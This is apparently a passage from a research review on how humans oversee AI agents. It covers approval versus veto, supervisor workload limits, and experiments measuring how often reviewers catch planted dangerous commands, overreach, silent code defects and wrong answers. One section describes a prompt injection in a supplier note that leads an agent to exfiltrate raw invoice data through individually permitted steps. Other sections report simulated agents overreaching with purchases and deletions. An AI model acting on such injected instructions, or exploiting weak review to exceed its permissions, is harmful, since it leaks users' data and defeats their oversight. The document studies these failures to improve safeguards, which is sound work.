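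Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, compared the independence calculation with the results of 19 models on chains of up to 20 connected software tasks. Based on the models' success on single tasks, the calculation predicted that they would complete 41.4% of the longest chains, but they completed 74.4%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the end of each chain and the earlier steps that later ones depended on. The researchers attribute the rest to correlation, since a model that handles the early tasks in a chain tends to handle the later ones. Direct measurements of this correlation are rarer and weaker. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found a small positive correlation between step errors in one of four conditions.

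When errors are correlated, most runs contain none for a reviewer to catch and a few contain many. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, similarly describes outcomes as either fine or catastrophically derailed, with no reliable way yet to predict which. Reviewing a fixed share of all actions would then waste most of the effort on runs that are going well, so a check that can recognise a derailed run early is worth more.

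Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for such opportunities in 95 failed runs, using a Claude model to annotate them. The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. They also give a simple model, with illustrative parameters, of what catching errors early could achieve. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If errors are never repaired, about 10% of runs last 100 steps without failing. If an error has a 25% chance of being repaired at each step, about 60% do.

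Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that it stays constant for each minute the task would take a human, but later abandoned this after a new analysis suggested that the risk declines as the task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In one set of test results, they were evidence against a constant or declining risk for five leading models, though in a newer set the answer depended on how the testers had estimated human working times. Until this is settled, the main argument for early checks is that early errors spoil more of the later work.

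### Choosing which decisions to escalate

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, use a company's past records to choose which steps an agent may take alone. The records cover 251,734 purchasing cases at a multinational company, from order to payment. Pal and Bhattacharya use a Markov model of the process, in which the probability of each next step depends only on the current state. A state combines the latest activity with details such as the item type, the value involved, and whether an employee or a computer system acted.

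The agent must escalate to a person if any of three conditions holds:

- the records contain fewer than 50 examples of the state;
- the next step is too uncertain, measured by its entropy (two bits of entropy equal a choice among four equally likely steps);
- the value at stake is too high.

All other states form the autonomous region. Each step there has a low cost, each escalation has a higher cost, and each autonomous error has a penalty, which corresponds to L. Widening the region reduces escalations but increases errors.

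Pal and Bhattacharya built a simulated agent from the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. The agent always chose the step that had most often come next in those earlier cases. With the entropy limit at two bits, 42.3% of the test cases stayed inside the autonomous region throughout, but only 16.1% did so without any mismatch with the recorded steps. So about 62% of the cases that no person would have seen contained at least one mismatch. This share is high even though the agent matched the record on 63.7% of its autonomous steps, because a case usually has several such steps.

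A case counted as safely completed if the agent either escalated or matched the record at every step. Multiplying the step probabilities predicted that 40.4% of cases would be safely completed, but 49.6% were. The prediction was too low because the steps are correlated here too, and a case that follows the usual route tends to stay on it.

Lowering the limit to 1.5 bits raised safe completion to 55.6% and the average number of escalations per case from 2.26 to 3.02. This is roughly 13 extra escalations for each additional case completed safely. If an escalation costs $1 more than letting the agent act, the stricter limit is worthwhile only when failing to complete a case safely costs more than about $13. The true threshold is higher, since the calculation assumes that people always get escalated steps right.

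The 16.1% measures agreement with past practice, not safety. A mismatch may have been an acceptable alternative, and if the agent copied an employee's mistake, the test counted that as a match. A real agent could do better than this one, which used no language model and followed the most common path.

The records also limit how well anyone can estimate p. Even with 1.6 million recorded events, about one step in eight was of a kind that appeared fewer than 1,000 times. For those steps, a company couldn't use its own history to tell a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one several times lower.

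## Teleoperation and supervisory control experiments

Researchers compared approval with veto well before language-model agents existed, mostly by having people supervise simulated aircraft, robots or air traffic. They call approval "management by consent" (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) and a supervisory veto "management by exception" (level 6).

Management by exception comes from office work. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace it to writers such as Frederick Taylor, who advised in 1911 that managers should read only short summaries in which an assistant had marked the unusually good and bad results. Engineers applied the idea to automated machinery in the 1970s, with a computer as the assistant. Taylor's manager read about work that had already happened, so the original version is closer to full delegation with a weekly report than to a veto.

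### Consent compared with exception

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) asked operators to supervise one, two or four simulated aircraft under manual control, management by consent or management by exception. Management by consent produced the best performance and the best situation awareness, which is a supervisor's knowledge of what the system is doing and will do next. Performance under manual control fell sharply as the number of aircraft rose. This summary comes from *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), which also describes a follow-up study with less clear-cut results.

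Ruff and four colleagues (2004) again compared management by consent with management by exception and found no significant difference in performance or workload. One likely reason is that the operators didn't use management by exception as intended. The computer could act if they didn't respond in time, but they usually carried out the announced action themselves before the deadline. In practice, the experiment therefore compared approval with approval under a deadline. A follow-up varied the time allowed for a veto. Shorter limits raised workload and worsened performance, and there was still no difference between consent and exception.

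A company that replaces approvals with vetoes may therefore save little staff time, because staff may answer every notice anyway. If it then shortens the delay before the agent acts to speed up the work, it puts staff under more pressure.

Liu, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies*, made the same comparison with pilots, air traffic controllers and people who were neither. They found no significant differences in performance, workload or situation awareness between consent and exception, or among the three groups. The experiment could have missed a real difference. But neither of these later comparisons reproduced the advantage consent had in 2002, so the 2002 result is weak grounds for expecting approval to improve performance.

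None of these experiments tested batched approval. The closest evidence comes from *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018), in which six pairs of video-game players shared a pool of simulated aircraft on surveillance missions. In one condition, players could start a series of subtasks with a single command, such as one to monitor a road. They were more accurate overall and had higher mission scores in this condition than when they controlled everything manually or had only camera-management tools. This suggests that people can benefit from delegating work in packages. However, the players chose each package themselves from a prepared list, which is easier than checking a plan written by an agent.

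### A thirty-second veto

Mitchell and colleagues ran their own experiment with 12 people, nine of whom were military officers or officer trainees. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft that had 19 targets to destroy in 30 minutes, each within a narrow time window. The researchers assigned three people to each of four levels of automation:

| Level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale | What the computer did |
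|---|---|
| 1 (manual) | Listed the schedule as text |
| 2 (passive) | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline |
| 4 (active) | Also predicted busy periods and suggested delaying some targets |
| 6 (super active) | Drew the timeline, and armed and fired by itself after giving up to 30 seconds' notice |

Each participant did one session with 7 unplanned changes, such as a new target or a failed aircraft, and one with 13. With 7 changes, the level of automation made no significant difference to the mission score. With 13, people using management by exception scored significantly higher than those at the active level, but not significantly higher than those at the manual or passive levels. Their aircraft also spent the least time waiting for attention.

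Operators using management by exception were better at following the current situation but no better at predicting what would happen next. In a later article on the same experiment, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell describe this measure as operators' answers to questions asked during the session. But in the original report, the researchers had discarded those questions, whose validity they doubted, and used observers' ratings instead. The ratings were based partly on delays and missed targets that the researchers attributed to lost awareness, so they aren't independent evidence that awareness improved performance.

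The detailed results give little support for the claim in the original report's summary that management by exception also led to more cases of an aircraft destroying a friendly target by mistake. These errors were attacks on targets that commanders had removed from the mission, a change that operators learned about from a red message and a sound. There were only eight errors, one at the slower tempo and seven at the faster one. Each level had about 15 opportunities for such an error, and the difference between levels was far from significant (p = 0.878). Manual control had the most errors, even though no aircraft could fire without a command at that level.

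Mitchell and colleagues suspect that people using management by exception became complacent and let the computer fire without checking. This is plausible, but the same people correctly cancelled arming or firing 13 times. They used the veto button five times and took the extra steps to remove the target from the aircraft's plan the other eight. Measuring their vigilance by veto button presses alone would have missed more than half of these interventions.

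The experiment also can't settle whether consent is better than exception, because it left out level 5, where the computer would have acted after approval. Cummings and Mitchell treat the active level as the closest to consent and contrast its poor results with those of Ruff and colleagues, but at that level the computer only suggested schedule changes, and people still had to arm and fire by hand. Cummings and Mitchell attribute the active level's poor results to the predictions of busy periods, which led people to keep rearranging the whole schedule while neglecting more urgent tasks.

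Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable where a wrong action would be very harmful, even if it improves overall performance. Eight errors are too few to establish this, but the effect of inattention is a better argument for it. If a supervisor misses a message, the aircraft fires on the wrong target under management by exception, whereas under management by consent it doesn't fire. Requiring approval therefore protects better against inattention whenever acting wrongly does much more harm than failing to act, though it doesn't help if the supervisor approves without looking.

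### When the automation fails

Average performance can hide what happens when automation fails, because failures are rare. Kaber and colleagues (2000), in *Design of Automation for Telerobots*, studied people working with a remotely controlled robot and found that more automation improved performance in normal operation but worsened people's responses when the automation failed.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often failures occur. Suppose more automation saves ten minutes on a normal day but adds eight hours to the recovery from each failure. It saves time overall only if failures are more than 48 days apart. A week-long trial would probably contain no failures, so the automation would appear only to save time. To measure the added recovery time, the company would have to cause some failures deliberately during the trial.

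People may also hesitate to step in because they don't know what the automation is already doing about a problem. Dekker and Woods describe a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often let faults escalate. They couldn't see the automatic process clearly and weren't sure how their own actions would interfere with its corrections. Someone supervising a coding agent can face the same difficulty, since editing a file that the agent is halfway through repairing may make things worse.

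### Early and late intervention

Dekker and Woods studied the decision to intervene. In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed letting pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, with air traffic controllers intervening only when necessary. No such system existed yet, so the researchers taught the proposed rules to working professionals and gave them simulated incidents to resolve.

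In the main example, four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher (who plans and follows flights for an airline) gathered around a picture of a radar screen. Two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft lost its radio. It had just reported starting a climb, and now its altitude reports had stopped as well. The group couldn't agree whether it would head for the nearest suitable airport or continue to its home base. They considered four ways to intervene, starting with the most forceful:

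- Controllers could take charge of every incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart. One participant said this would be "a mad scramble".
- Pilots could announce every manoeuvre before making it, but the controllers would receive too many messages just when they were busiest.
- Controllers could take charge of only the leading aircraft. They would then be directing some aircraft while others came up behind and flew as they pleased, which might bring them closer together.
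- Controllers could warn everybody about the silent aircraft, but they couldn't tell anyone where it was going.

The group never agreed on any of these, and one controller eventually asked whether they had to do anything at all.

Dekker and Woods argue that training can't remove the dilemma air traffic controllers face over when to intervene. A controller who intervenes early doesn't yet know which aircraft are in danger, so the intervention has to affect many of them. This delays traffic, and pilots who see no problem may object. A controller who waits has better evidence but less time, and must give detailed instructions as the situation deteriorates.

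In the earlier formula for a veto, waiting raises the catch rate d but lowers s, the share of the loss that a stop prevents. Suppose a supervisor who acts on the first odd sign recognises 40% of harmful runs, all in time to prevent the whole loss. If they wait for firm evidence, they recognise 90%, but a stop then prevents only 40% of the loss on average. Acting early prevents 40% of the total loss and waiting prevents 36%, despite the much better evidence. However, acting early also stops more runs that were going well.

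This study shows what makes intervention difficult, but not how often controllers would fail. It had only six participants and no comparison group, and the researchers designed the incidents to be hard. But the participants couldn't agree even without a time limit, and real controllers would have to decide while the aircraft kept moving.

An alarm doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to choose when it sounds. An alarm that is too sensitive repeatedly interrupts the supervisor before there is anything to see, and one that isn't sensitive enough sounds only when there is already a crisis. Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine instead report continuously how hard it is working to keep things under control, so that the supervisor can investigate before taking over. They also distinguish an anomaly, something going wrong in the process, from an exception, a judgement that whoever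 is handling the anomaly won't cope. For a coding agent, one failed test is an anomaly. If the agent has tried the same repair five times, the supervisor has reason to call it an exception.

Reports of difficulty would help when an agent is struggling, but some errors cause no difficulty. In the customer clean-up, the search for inactive customers ran without trouble but returned sixty wrong names.

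Dekker and Woods also expect supervisors to have trouble learning from experience. After a narrow escape, supervisors tend to intervene earlier, so they never find out whether the problem would have resolved itself. The early interventions start to look unnecessary, and the supervisors wait longer again until the next narrow escape. With software agents, a company can break this cycle by letting a copy of the stopped agent finish the job in shadow mode to see whether the intervention was necessary.

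### How many machines one person can supervise

A supervisor can look after several machines if each can work alone for a while. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, by Crandall and Goodrich, plots a robot's effectiveness against the time since its operator last attended to it. For a robot under direct remote control, the curve drops almost at once. For a fully autonomous robot it stays flat, but usually at a lower level, because greater autonomy tends to limit the range of tasks a robot can handle. Most robots fall between the two.

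Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to put it back on course. While one machine is working unattended, the operator has time to help NT / IT others. Adding the first machine gives the limit:

number of machines = NT / IT + 1

If a machine can work alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, its operator can help five others while it works, so one operator can handle at most six machines. Handling six leaves the operator no spare time and works only if the machines need help one after another. Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that operators should spend no more than 70% of their time interacting with machines. That is 8.4 minutes of each 12-minute cycle, enough for four machines.

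The formula also assumes that the operator notices immediately when a machine needs help. Mitchell and colleagues therefore divided the time that their aircraft spent waiting into three parts:

- interaction waiting, while the operator was dealing with that aircraft;
- queue waiting, while the operator was busy with another aircraft;
- situation awareness waiting, when the operator hadn't realised that the aircraft needed anything.

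Situation awareness waiting, the time before people noticed a problem, made up 63% of the total delay at the slower tempo and 72% at the faster one. Queue waiting made up 5% and 11%, which leaves about 32% and 17% for interaction. A faster way of giving commands therefore wouldn't fix most of the delay.

Mitchell and colleagues add queue waiting and situation awareness waiting to the interaction time in the formula. If the machine in the example waits throughout its two minutes of help, and those two minutes are 32% of its total waiting time, it waits 6.25 minutes altogether and the limit falls to 10 / 6.25 + 1 = 2.6 machines. The same calculation for the faster tempo gives less than two.

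| Assumption | Limit |
|---|---|
| The operator notices every problem at once and is always busy | 6 |
| The operator is busy at most 70% of the time | 4.2 |
| Waiting is divided as at the slower tempo | 2.6 |
| Waiting is divided as at the faster tempo | 1.85 |

This adjustment is probably too harsh, because it treats unnoticed waiting as if it used up the operator's time. An operator who hasn't noticed a stalled machine is free to help the others, but the company loses the stalled machine's work. With no extra waiting, each of the six machines works for ten minutes out of every 12, so together they do the work of five that never stop. If each also waits another 4.25 minutes per cycle, the six do the work of only 3.7. Someone who needs the machines to keep working, or to stay out of danger, will therefore want fewer of them per person.

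Mitchell and colleagues conclude that there will always be a clear limit to the number of vehicles a person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles are. Their formula implies a limit for any given neglect time, but the limit keeps rising as neglect time increases. In the example, increasing neglect time from 10 to 100 minutes raises the limit from 2.6 to 17 vehicles. They also didn't test their conclusion, since everyone in their experiment supervised four aircraft.

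Better displays can raise the limit too. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, asked five experienced military operators to monitor the condition of five simulated aircraft by comparing on-screen readings with a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, and the operators couldn't imagine managing a sixth. The researchers then marked abnormal readings and displayed all the aircraft at once. The time per aircraft fell to two minutes, and the operators could monitor ten without getting slower. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the same five people took part each time.

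With more automation, these operators could monitor up to 15 aircraft efficiently. When they also had to manage the missions and onboard equipment, they could handle only three. Any claim about how many agents one person can supervise should therefore specify what that person must do for each.

### Applying the findings to software agents

In the 2005 experiment, an aircraft that needed attention was often circling on a map in plain view. A software agent that is waiting for approval can send a notification, which should eliminate much of the unnoticed waiting. But an agent that is doing the wrong thing sends no such notification, and its log may look much like that of an agent doing the right thing. The finding that people miss problems also applies to software agents, but the main concern with them is unnoticed errors, since an unnoticed wait usually only causes a delay.

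A person with 30 seconds to stop an aircraft has time to look at the target. An agent that deletes ten customer records a second would delete 300 during a 30-second inspection and all 1,200 in two minutes. Watching and interrupting is therefore less useful for fast software than for aircraft. A delay before the action still works, but the company has to add it.

A supervisor can often pause a software agent for ten minutes with little disruption, whereas the controllers in Dekker and Woods's study couldn't halt aircraft in mid-air while they gathered evidence. Intervening early therefore does much less harm, which weakens the dilemma over when to intervene, at least where the agent can pause without leaving a job half done.

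Being able to pause agents also helps a supervisor who has too many of them. Cummings and Mitchell describe two overloaded operators, each managing four aircraft. One concentrated on some of the aircraft and let the rest wait, and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four at once and missed six. Two people can't prove much, but letting some agents wait is easier with software, because a paused agent doesn't miss a target or drift into enemy fire as an aircraft can.

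Nobody can call back a weapon after it has fired, so Cummings and Mitchell's warning against management by exception applies to agents whose actions also can't be undone, such as sending emails or permanently deleting records. It applies much less to an agent that edits files when the company keeps every earlier version. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that higher levels of automation may suit reconnaissance missions, where less is at stake in each action.

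Participants in the 2005 experiment had at least 90 minutes of training and had to reach a minimum standard before starting. Supervision was their only job, and at the faster tempo something unexpected happened about every two minutes. Staff who remotely assist driverless cars work in somewhat similar conditions. An office worker with an AI agent may have had no training, has other work to do, and might see one dangerous action a month. The experiments probably overestimate how well such a person would use a veto.

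The limits of three, four or 15 machines don't apply to AI agents either, but a company can use the same method to estimate its own limit. It can record how long its agents work before someone has to correct them, how long each correction takes, and how long problems go unnoticed. If an agent typically works for 40 minutes and each correction takes ten, the simple formula gives a limit of five agents per person. If problems also go unnoticed for ten minutes on average, Mitchell and colleagues' version lowers the limit to three.

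## Experiments on people reviewing AI agents

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. They may be clicking without reading, or the agent may mostly ask to do reasonable things. To tell these explanations apart, researchers plant a mistake and count how many reviewers stop it.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

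Anthropic published the largest experiment of this kind in August 2026, when it announced that automated review would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

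The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Both stopped 137 commands, and both allowed 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

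If a company ran a command only when both reviewers allowed it, it would stop 943 of these commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than with the automated reviewer alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where a second reviewer is most needed. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the automated reviewer would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

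The experiment also provides direct evidence of approval fatigue. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, so some of the decline could come from differences between long and short sessions. Testers who click through prompts quickly may also reach the fiftieth sooner.

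Fatigue explains only a small part of the poor result, since testers missed 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Turan's simulated reviewer still caught 20% when exhausted, more than the 17% these testers caught when fresh. A company that halves the number of prompts but leaves them just as hard to judge should expect only a modest improvement.

The 13.6% rate may not apply to developers protecting their own work. The testers had nothing of their own at stake and could reasonably assume that a command in a test environment wouldn't hurt anyone. Their skill is also unclear, because Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, while the chart caption that Willison quotes calls them developers.

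Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the average, though fairly precise with 1,053 testers, can't show whether everyone would catch about one in seven or one person in seven would catch them all. A company choosing its reviewers would want to know which is true. The results also leave out how often testers refused safe commands, which matters because a reviewer who blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless.

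Finally, Anthropic sells the automated reviewer and published the result to support making it the default. With a gap of 75 percentage points, a more realistic test would probably still favour the automated reviewer on commands like these, though perhaps by much less. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Someone who sets aside time to inspect one important change may do far better than a tester on the fifty-first prompt, but this experiment didn't test that.

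### Requests in plain language

People review an agent's requests better when they can understand them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Every prompt described the action in ordinary words.

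One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. Plain language probably helped, but the task was also easier because more than a third of the actions were overreach and there were only 18 prompts. Overreach also isn't always harmful. In this group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested call that many travellers would welcome, while only 35% let it delete the timesheet.

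For another 44 people, an AI model allowed eight of the actions and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user for a final decision. The users approved 46% of the overreach. They had fewer prompts and spent longer on each (about 12 seconds instead of eight), but they blocked no more of the overreach.

The remaining 35 people set standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending, sending, deleting and reading private information), they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". This group blocked only 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. In 24 of 56 cases, people approved an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

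Yan can't tell why the group that set rules approved so much. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but the study also recruited part of the group later instead of assigning everyone at random. The initial random sample gave a similar result. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from per-action approval remained, but the difference from automated screening did not.

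All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a company can't judge its approval process by asking staff whether they feel in control. It also shouldn't count an "ask" rule as a limit on the agent. "Ask" is per-action approval, so it stops a bad action only if the reviewer rejects it.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Sometimes even a careful approver can't judge a request, because the problem lies in earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient,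 and the file name is ordinary. Someone who sees only this request can't tell that approving it would break the user's restriction.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. Approving a plan beforehand wouldn't prevent it either, since the original plan would have been harmless. Reviewing the staged email could prevent it if the approver opened the attachment or knew where its contents came from.

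Their proposed solution, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, organises the approval request around its consequences. Software records the agent's actual tool calls and tracks which files came from which data, without relying on the agent's own account. If the agent builds a file from several sources, the software treats the file as descended from all of them. The approval screen then shows:

- the user's original restriction, word for word;
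- the exact tool, file and recipient;
- a statement of the combined effect, such as that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor;
- links to the recorded events behind that statement.

The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the approver still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

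| Approval screen | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description with exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The ledger contained the same facts as the full log, so comparing the two shows the benefit of organising them. After statistical adjustment, people with the ledger approved malicious requests 7.9 percentage points less often than people with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. The ledger may be no better than the log at preventing harmful approvals, though people decided faster with it. When a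 violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log.

More information also has a price. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and would cost $5,000, and that each wrong refusal costs $20, as in the earlier example. Over 1,000 requests, replacing the short description with the ledger would prevent about $1,540 of harm on average. It would also cause 58 more wrong refusals, costing about $1,170, and take 4.7 more hours of reviewers' time. That is close to breaking even. If the harmful action would cost $50,000 instead, the ledger would prevent about $15,400 of harm and would clearly be worthwhile. A company could therefore keep a short prompt for routine actions and use the detailed screen for the dangerous ones. (This calculation assumes that people would do as well with rare attacks as they did when half the requests were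 malicious, which is optimistic.)

The ledger also depends on the monitor that supplies its statements. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, or 89.2%. It detected 86% of cumulative violations, and 60% when the researchers removed the tracking of where files came from. When the monitor could block actions by itself, one agent carried out harmful actions in 5.0% of attacked runs, down from 43.3%, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104.

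These tests used small models and scripted scenarios, and the monitor could normally see everything the agent did. With incomplete records, it detected only 64% of cumulative violations. It also blocked actions it couldn't assess, which reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%. A company whose agent works through outside services would often have incomplete records. The researchers also didn't test what people do when the ledger's statement is wrong. An approver who reads in the ledger that an attachment contains only totals may have less reason to open it.

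### Reviewing finished code

In batched approval of staged changes, a programmer lets an agent finish a piece of code and then decides whether to accept it, rather than approving each edit. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python.

Each participant used a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of them, the agent wrote correct code. In two, the code contained a blatant defect that made the automatic checks fail and produced a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, the code contained a silent defect that the checks didn't detect. The instructions warned everyone that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart activity and breathing.

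People readily noticed the blatant defects but fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones, or 39%. (One task had no usable result.) In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how carefully and successfully people think they have checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly do to check) and effective oversight (whether they find and fix the defect). A reviewer can do well on the first two and still miss the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had usually also done more than run the required check.

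| What participants did | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Made at least one additional check | 65 of 71 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop-off was between checking something and checking something relevant. In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they produced the evidence they needed but didn't understand it. A record that an employee opened the code and ran a test is therefore weak evidence that they could have caught a mistake. A company would learn much more by planting known errors and seeing whether employees catch them.

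Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Neither gaze nor the physiological measurements reliably distinguished success from failure, so a company couldn't use such sensors to check that its reviewers are paying attention.

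Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. The feedback may have helped, but practice could also explain the improvement. Visible failures may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this needs a larger study.

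The 39% depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose, because the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The tasks also had no real consequences. One participant said they would have checked more if the work had seemed serious.

### Reading the agent's record

Under full delegation, people review the work afterwards, often from a trace, a record of the agent's steps and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traces help people find errors. Its three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, and each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

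In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan and take over the browser, and the agent had to ask before irreversible actions. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 had the wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, a participant trusted a log that listed three items in a food order when the browser showed two. Being able to intervene didn't help participants with errors they hadn't noticed.

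In the second study, participants judged whether finished answers were correct, using one of three summaries alongside the full trace:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with it.
- A short explanation linked each claim to screenshots. People recognised 52%.
- A checklist gave the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 65%.

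Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks paired with the checklist may have been easier. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can visit the right sites in a sensible order and still copy the wrong price.

The third study compared the ordinary trace with a version that added the checklist and linked it to the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each version, and half of the answers were wrong. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new version and 35 with the old. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either version, and that the new version did better only because they accepted two more correct answers.

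People who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new version, down from 271. But among people who missed an error, average confidence was higher with the new version, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. There were only 11 missed errors per version, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The checklist may explain it, because it followed the agent's own account and gave a green tick to requirements the agent had wrongly recorded as complete. A checklist based on independent records, like those behind the consent ledger, would avoid this mistake.

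Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave participants web access and about five minutes per answer, and many did the task themselves. Redoing the task is a good way to check an answer, but it removes most of the benefit of using an agent. People are likely to check less thoroughly in ordinary work. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, several interviewees skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because it took too much time or contained too much information.

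These studies concerned answers, which a user can still reject when the review comes late. Reviewing an irreversible action after it has happened is a much weaker safeguard, even if the reviewer reads every line.

### Comparing the grades

No published experiment seems to have compared all four grades of delegation on the same task. Comparing catch rates from separate experiments is a poor substitute, because the experiments differ in much more than the grade.

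| Experiment | What people reviewed | How common the errors were | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Single commands | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | Single actions in plain language | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Single actions, with four approval screens | Half of requests | 45% to 76% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code | Silent defects in a third of tasks | 39% |
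| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Finished answers | Half of answers | 54% |

The rates for single actions run from 14% to 76%, and the rates for finished work fall within that range. A company can therefore infer very little about how many mistakes a person will catch from the fact that the person approves each action. The lowest rate comes from the experiment with the rarest errors, which is also the most similar to supervising an agent that usually works. That experiment also had different requests, participants and incentives, so rarity may not be the main cause. A researcher could test this by giving everyone the same approval screen and varying only the share of harmful requests.

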